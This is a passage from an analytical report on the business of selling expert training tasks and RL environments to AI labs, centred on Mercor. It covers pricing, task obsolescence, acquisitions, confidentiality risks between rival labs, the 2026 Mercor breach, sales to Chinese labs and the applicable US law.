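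Test training can cost even more. Mercor's demonstration with about 1,800 tasks used about $500,000 of computing, equal to the profit on 1,000 such tasks. For a lab that buys 50,000 tasks, the same test would add $10 to the cost of each one. Small vendors can test on smaller models, which is cheaper but less informative. Hiring one researcher at $350,000 a year, the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for its environment job, would use up the profit on another 700 tasks.

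Payment per accepted task reduces vendors' profits further. If the lab rejects one task in ten after the vendor has paid the experts, the average profit per task made falls from $500 to $300, and if it rejects one in four, the profit falls to zero.

This way of paying also gives the vendor a reason to keep quiet about some of its findings. Suppose a lab plans to order 1,000 tasks, and the vendor's researchers discover that 300 would be enough. Telling the lab would save it $1.4 million but would cost the vendor $350,000 in profit. An honest vendor might tell the lab anyway and hope for more orders later, but the lab would get more reliable advice if it paid for the research separately. Foody's method of pricing by the customer's goal could also work, as long as the fee doesn't rise with the number of tasks.

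Mercor plans to spend part of its new funding from investors on research, tests and environments, and 虎嗅网 reports that the company has hired several researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere for a new research department. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries. A start-up without hundreds of millions of dollars from investors would find it hard to match this spending unless a lab agreed to cover the cost.

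### How better models make old tasks worthless

Tasks also lose value over time. A lab may drop a task once its model passes about 70% of the time, so if a vendor waits too long for a fifth buyer, the labs may no longer need its tasks. The top APEX-Agents score rose from 24% to 84% during 2026. Changes to the test explain part of that rise, but many similar training tasks must also have become too easy for the leading labs' models within the year.

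Vendors can still offer old tasks to developers with weaker models, though this second market may be limited. Foody said at the Sequoia Capital event that experts are essential for teaching a model at the frontier, but that a model weaker than Kimi K3, a leading open model, can learn from tasks that K3 creates. The developers most likely to want last year's expert tasks could therefore generate substitutes. This is a particular risk for Mercor, which has put hundreds of millions of dollars into ready-made datasets.

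In an article, andersonbcdefg goes further and argues that if models keep improving, fewer and fewer people will be able to teach them anything. Eventually, on this view, only someone like the mathematician Terence Tao will be good enough, and OpenAI can contact him without going through a marketplace.

Mercor told 虎嗅网 that labs have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need, but it has an interest in saying so because it would sell them much of the rest. Foody makes a stronger argument in his November announcement, that a model also needs information about how a particular company does things. A model could be better at accounting than any accountant and still lack information about which invoices one firm sends to its legal department. Because this information is private, people who can supply it remain useful however capable the model becomes.

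### Why Mercor bought Deeptune

Environments can stay useful longer than the tasks inside them. OpenAI reuses websites it has bought when it trains later models, and a vendor that owns a replica of Excel can keep writing harder tasks for it. But a lab that has bought the replica outright doesn't need to pay for it again, so its lasting value to the vendor is mostly in what the vendor can build on it.

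Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026 for an undisclosed sum. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Deeptune's team had copied hundreds of business applications over two years and supplied environments to frontier labs and to Mercor. At the known prices of $20,000 to $300,000 each, just 200 such copies would cost $4 million to $60 million. By owning the team, Mercor avoids paying another company's margin and can sell a lab the software, tasks and graders together.

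In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) argued that a model becomes good at a job only by practising repeatedly where the work takes place. Less than four months before the acquisition closed, he invested his own money in Deeptune's $43 million funding round. He told Lazarus that a possible acquisition was the main reason.

The purchase of Deeptune gave its investors an exit without the company having to find customers beyond the labs, and other environment start-ups with two or three customers may hope for the same. One purchase doesn't establish that the market will shrink to the three to five leaders that Wing VC predicts.

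### Ordinary companies as customers

Mercor is also trying to depend less on labs. It offers to build a private benchmark from a company's own work, test models on it, and then train an open model to do better. 茄子 reports that Mercor's fundraising documents list the financial firms Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. Adarsh Hiremath, Mercor's other co-chief executive, says a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail at a particular business because of that business's systems, policies and unusual cases.

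The company forecasts that AI start-ups and large businesses will provide more of its revenue than model developers by 2028, and that developers' share will fall below a third by 2030. In the first half of 2026, customers other than model developers provided only about 9%. Their spending would have to grow about tenfold to match what developers spend now, and by more if developers' spending also grows. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures told Riley that he expects more companies to buy expert data as open models improve, but his firm invested in the November round.

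Scale AI made a similar change earlier. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* notes that most of its early revenue came from a few companies working on self-driving cars, including Uber, Lyft and Tesla. Scale later found a much bigger market in AI labs, but that market also had only a few large buyers. Mercor's plan would reduce the risk more, because thousands of companies could use a private benchmark.

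Each of those benchmarks would be custom work that Mercor can't sell to anyone else, and the orders will often be smaller than a lab's. At a profit of $500 per task, a bank that buys 200 tasks would contribute $100,000 towards research, compared with $25 million from a lab that buys 50,000. But most banks don't employ people who can diagnose a model's failures or design its training, so they may be more willing than a frontier lab to pay for that research as a separate service.

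## Confidentiality when a vendor serves rival labs

For now, nearly all of Mercor's revenue comes from companies that compete with one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all bought from Mercor, and each has had to tell it things the others would like to know.

### What a vendor learns from an order

A lab that orders 1,000 tasks about insurance claims from a pure data provider reveals that it wants its next model to handle such claims, and the deadline suggests when that model is due. The lab wants tasks that its current model usually fails, so it has to describe the failures or let the vendor's writers test their drafts on the model. It also has to explain its grading. If the lab deducts 8 points for promising to pay an excluded claim and 1 for leaving out the policy number, the vendor can see which mistakes worry the lab most.

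A research partner would learn much more. It might read several hundred attempts by an unreleased model and find that the model overlooks amendments attached to the policy. It might then test three sets of practice tasks meant to fix this and find that two change nothing and one raises the pass rate from 10% to 35%. A competitor that learned which two sets failed could save a lot of computing, though those results may never appear in any dataset the vendor delivers.

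Some vendors already see unreleased models. Mercor says it tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 before Anthropic launched them, while OpenAI was also a customer. It also markets its training data using benchmarks that rank both companies' models.

According to Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, labs train on the data they buy, find what the model still can't do, and order more to fill the gaps. He says years of this have concentrated know-how in a few vendors, and cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. So the experience that makes a vendor worth hiring as a research partner comes partly from r ​ivals' orders. A lab that hires one benefits from what its competitors paid to learn, and should expect them to benefit from its own orders too.

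The clients' interests can conflict even if nothing leaks. If the amendment tasks would help every lab's model, the vendor may earn most by selling them to everyone, but the lab whose model exposed the weakness would rather keep them to itself. Two labs may also want the same specialists in the same month, and the vendor has to decide which lab gets the best people.

### Meta's investment in Scale AI

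Scale AI had worked for several competing labs for years when Meta bought 49% of it for about $14 billion in June 2025. Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave within days, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. The reported reason was that rival labs feared their plans and technical methods could leak. TechCrunch's *Micro1, a Scale AI competitor, touts crossing $100M ARR* says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reportedly cut ties with Scale after the deal, although OpenAI said it had begun winding down the work earlier.

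Scale said it would remain independent and safeguard its customers' data. It may have kept that promise, since these reports contain no claim that any customer's data reached Meta. But safeguarding the data couldn't do much about what Wang remembered. He had run Scale while it was filling Google's orders and now worked for one of Google's competitors, so even without taking any files, he could remember which kinds of data Google had been buying.

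Scale had problems besides Meta's investment. *Feeding the machine* puts Scale's 2024 revenue at a reported $870 million, below Kourabi and Patel's figure of more than $1.4 billion. It also says Surge had already overtaken Scale, with more than $1 billion. If the lower figure for Scale is right, some customers were probably choosing other vendors before they had any reason to worry about Meta.

Scale was still in business in late 2026. It helped grade the Remote Labor Index, and Dagher named it in September among the main American data providers. It is hard to tell how much lab work it has won back, because a private company doesn't have to publish its revenue. The valuation of more than $29 billion that 虎嗅网 quotes dates from Meta's investment, before the departures took full effect.

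Dagher thinks labs would lose too much by leaving the vendors with the most know-how, and the headline of *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) describes Mercor as able to put a chokehold on OpenAI and Anthropic. But the departures from Scale suggest that labs can leave a major vendor, at least when others can take over the work. TechCrunch reports that Mercor, Surge and the smaller vendor Micro1 grew faster afterwards. Those vendors also serve several labs, so the labs that left a supplier partly owned by a rival still shared suppliers with their rivals.

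Ownership could cause the same problem at other vendors. According to 虎嗅网, Tencent was expected to join Alibaba in investing in UniPat, the Chinese data company, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Tencent and Alibaba both develop their own models, so another Chinese lab might hesitate to show UniPat where its model fails. Nvidia is both an investor in Mercor and a customer, though it owns far less than 49%. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) raises a related concern that foreign investors in American data companies might gain access to valuable data and intellectual property.

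### The Mercor breach

Less than a year after its investment in Scale drove other labs away from that vendor, Meta pulled back from Mercor over a leak. On March 30, 2026, a hacking group claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data allegedly included candidates' profiles and personal details, video interviews with experts, source code and other confidential business information. The hackers allegedly offered it for $1 million, without promising the buyer exclusive use. Mercor was then paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, so if the data included many finished projects, the buyer would get them for a tiny fraction of what they cost to make.

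Kannegieter wrote in early April that nobody outside knew how much training data or information about labs' methods the hackers had taken, as opposed to records about the experts. Hackers selling stolen data also have a reason to exaggerate what they have. The contractors' loss may last the longest, because a person can't replace a face or a voice, and it's hard to get a new Social Security number. For the labs, stolen tasks would lose value as models improved, but a record of which training methods had worked could stay useful for longer.

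Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared the breach had exposed secrets about how labs develop their models. It had not resumed them by July. The other large customers seem to have stayed, judging by Foody's statements and Mercor's growing revenue. Perhaps less of their information was exposed, or they couldn't easily replace Mercor in the middle of a training run.

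At least seven class actions followed, and they concern the contractors' personal data. They may bring the contractors some compensation, but they aren't designed to establish what the hackers learned about the labs. A lab that found out would have little reason to publish it, since that would tell competitors what to look for.

Kannegieter worries that thefts like this could discourage companies from paying for custom data, if competitors can get it for much less. He wants the US government to help protect important data vendors, as the National Security Agency already does for some defence contractors. Such protection could make a break-in less likely, but it wouldn't affect what a vendor chooses to sell.

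### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers. Forbes reported in 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, two entrepreneurs told Forbes that they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives would know what their own companies spent but would probably have to guess what the others spent. The estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for environments.

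In November, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published its own investigation, which named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that the work and the strength of the evidence varied, so not all nine necessarily sold environments. The most specific finding was that Mercor appeared, from data ChinaTalk reviewed, to have sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee that suggested purchases, but it did not establish what Alibaba bought.

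Dagher also quotes Kourabi and Patel, who believe that Surge sells environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If they are right, GLM-4.6, the open model that Surge trained in a simulated shop for its CoreCraft experiment, may already have been trained in other Surge environments.

The vendors have said little. King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing didn't respond to the New York Post. Mercor did reply in December, after the founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised its sales to China. RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026), citing Forbes, reports that Mercor's chief acknowledged having Chinese customers but said they provided less than 1% of revenue, and that he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Micro1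 competes with Mercor and could gain customers the dispute drives away.

观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), also drawing on Forbes, puts China's share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at about 2%, lower than an earlier figure. Both figures could be right, because Mercor's total revenue has grown so fast that the same sales to China would now be a smaller share. If the 2% applied to the whole first half of 2026, those sales would be about $12 million, or $25 million a year, which is only a twentieth of the $500 million estimate. Either other vendors sell much more to China than Mercor does, or the estimate is too high.

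*Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Lambert, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited six organisations, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi, as well as Alibaba's Beijing office, and found that Chinese labs tend to build their own RL data instead of buying it. But $500 million divided among six labs is about $83 million each, while Hovde estimates that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on data companies. Chinese labs could therefore make most of their own data and still be large customers by a vendor's standards.

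Two people with knowledge of the plan told Osawa that Mercor intends to open an office in Asia. This suggests that the company expects its Chinese business to grow, unless a new law or pressure from its American customers prevents it.

### The case for stopping these sales

Dagher argues that the United States restricts exports of advanced chips but lets its companies sell China training data, which AI models also need. He thinks China couldn't easily replace this data because its own data industry is underdeveloped, and that making substitutes would take computing power and labour it could use elsewhere. EconoTimes, citing Forbes, says ready-made datasets may also save Chinese labs time they would otherwise spend testing training methods.

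The best public evidence that American expert tasks can help a Chinese model comes from Mercor. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model made by Alibaba, improved after training on Mercor's tasks. This makes it hard to argue that the data is useless to Chinese developers, though it doesn't show that Alibaba bought the tasks or that they would help its newer models as much.

King quotes Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that a company seeking US government business shouldn't help a developer the Pentagon has designated a Chinese military company. According to 观察者网, Surge has held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July 2026.

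ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or other harmful uses. But it didn't establish that vendors had sold any such environments to Chinese labs, and it cautioned that practice at ordinary coding doesn't necessarily teach a model to attack computers.

### The case for allowing them

The commercial argument for reselling a finished dataset is that an extra buyer costs almost nothing to serve. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says that thin margins and a short list of customers make resold datasets vendors' most profitable product, and concludes that public criticism won't stop the sales without a law. The Information points out that occasional spending cuts by American labs also push vendors to look for customers in new countries. Appen, an older Australian data company, increasingly serves Chinese developers.

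This argument is weaker for Mercor than for a small vendor. Mercor could give up less than 1% of its revenue fairly easily, but a start-up with three main customers might not survive losing one of them. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, draws a different conclusion from a small revenue share, treating the pressure over only 2% of one company's revenue as a sign of American anxiety.

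A ban could also strengthen Chinese vendors. UniPat and its Chinese rivals would face less foreign competition, and Chinese labs would have more reason to develop their own suppliers. Dagher expects that development to be slow and expensive for China. That may be true for a few years, but American vendors would find it hard to win the customers back afterwards.

### What American law covers

Dagher says that almost no laws govern American data vendors' dealings with Chinese AI companies. The closest is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, completed in April 2025, which restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China and several other countries. A company that sells in bulk Americans' location records or genetic data to a Chinese buyer can face civil and criminal penalties. But the program excludes data that doesn't relate to an individual, so it wouldn't cover a simulated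 computer shop with invented customers, or most rubrics and coding tasks.

Dagher wants the president to extend the program to what he calls AI development services. The government would list Chinese developers that American vendors couldn't sell to directly. For other customers, vendors would have to find out who owned each one and what it planned to train. He thinks this is practical because each vendor has only a handful of customers, and because existing law pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties they help collect.

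Whistleblowing might work less well than he hopes. Tens of thousands of contractors make the data, but vendors usually don't tell them who the client is, so most of them couldn't report a forbidden sale. The proposal also exempts anything available to the general public, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. So Mercor could keep publishing tasks, training programs and improved versions of Chinese models, and anyone in China could download them.

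The Chinese government may restrict exports of training data first. Dagher cites reports that its commerce ministry has consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about limiting transfers of important training data abroad.

### Separate teams and hidden client names

A vendor can assign separate teams to competing clients, as Mercor does for its most important ones, so that the people who read one lab's model failures don't write another lab's tasks. This prevents a lot of casual sharing, but some managers, engineers and salespeople will usually work across several teams. If all the teams keep their files on the same company systems, one break-in can also expose all of those files.

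Separation can also make a team harder to supervise. Forbes reported that the manager of Mercor's Anthropic account signed up two relatives, his father and his brother, as experts and paid them bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Colleagues discovered the fraud when they noticed that several projects had paid contractors more than Mercor had billed Anthropic. Mercor said it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing, but Forbes' sources said Anthropic hadn't known. Although this was theft and not a leak of secrets, a manager who could hide payments to his family might also have been able to hide a copied file.

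Hiding a lab's name mainly keeps contractors from learning who the client is. The vendor's managers still know, and the work itself can reveal a lot. Katya, the former journalist who trained models for Mercor, later judged chatbot conversations with real users. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), many of these users appeared to be in Malaysia and Vietnam and were practising their English. Even without the client's name, she could see who was using the product, what they used it for, and that the client cared about tone and following instructions. On a large project, thousands of people may see this kind of information, and some will talk to reporters.

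### Exclusivity clauses

A lab may pay four or five times the ordinary price for an exclusivity clause, which stops the vendor from selling the same tasks to anyone else but usually can't stop it from making similar ones. In the insurance example, the vendor could keep every task about policy amendments for the first lab, then sell a rival lab tasks about amendments to employment contracts. These would have different documents, experts and rubrics but would train the same habit. A broader clause could forbid all tasks about amendments, but the vendor would charge much more for it, and the two sides would probably argue about what it covered.

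Confidentiality clauses are also hard to enforce, because a lab can't inspect a competitor's training data and may never discover a breach. It could put distinctive invented details into its tasks and later check whether another company's model recognises them. This might work for text that the other model was trained to imitate, since models can memorise it. It is less promising for RL, where training may change how a model works without teaching it the wording of the task.

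虎嗅网 reports that buyers in China pay for exclusive rights, and that some also buy test questions to climb public rankings. A vendor that has written a lab's private test would have an incentive to sell it to such a buyer.

### Work inside the lab's own systems

A lab can keep its data off the vendor's computers by having contractors log in to the lab's own platform, as Anthropic does with many of its vendors and data labellers. The lab can then limit what each person sees, record what they open, and cut off access when a project ends. A break-in at the vendor shouldn't expose the lab's tasks, because they aren't stored there.

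If a vendor's monitoring software takes a screenshot while a contractor is logged in to a lab's private platform, the vendor gets a copy of material the lab wanted to keep confidential. Contractors say that the Mercor breach exposed screenshots of their computers. To keep such material out of the vendor's screenshots, a lab would have to forbid them or provide its own computers, and the vendor would then need another way to check contractors' hours.

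This arrangement suits a pure data provider better than a research partner. A contractor can write a rubric in a browser window, but a research partner needs to compare many attempts, run experiments and keep the results. The lab could let the partner do all that on the lab's own machines, with lab staff watching. But the lab would then be providing the model, the computing and much of the supervision, so it may prefer to hire the researchers directly.

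### Staff who change employers

None of these measures can erase what a researcher has learned. Suppose the researcher who discovered the problem with policy amendments moves to a team working for another lab. She doesn't need the old files to look for the same weakness, and she will skip the two remedies that failed. If the vendor forbids her to use any of this, the second lab pays for her experience without getting the benefit of it. The vendor could make her wait six months between clients, but it would have to pay her in the meantime, and in a market this crowded she might leave.

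In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor and a former Scale employee, Eugene Ling. The complaint alleges that Ling took more than 100 confidential documents, including material on Scale's strategies for its customers, and that while still at Scale he tried to win one of its largest customers for Mercor. Surya Midha, one of Mercor's founders, said that Ling had old documents in a personal online drive, that Mercor had never opened them, and that it had offered to have him destroy them.

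The suit was about Scale's secrets, but documents on how to serve a customer may also describe what that customer wants. An employee who leaves a vendor can therefore take a lab's information to a new employer that has no contract with the lab, and the lab may not hear about the move.

Trade-secret law is most useful when a lab can point to files. It can also protect information that exists only in someone's memory, but it doesn't stop people from using their general skills. California, where Scale and Mercor are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A court might well decide that the results of the two failed insurance experiments were a secret, but the lab would first have to find out that a competitor had skipped those experiments.
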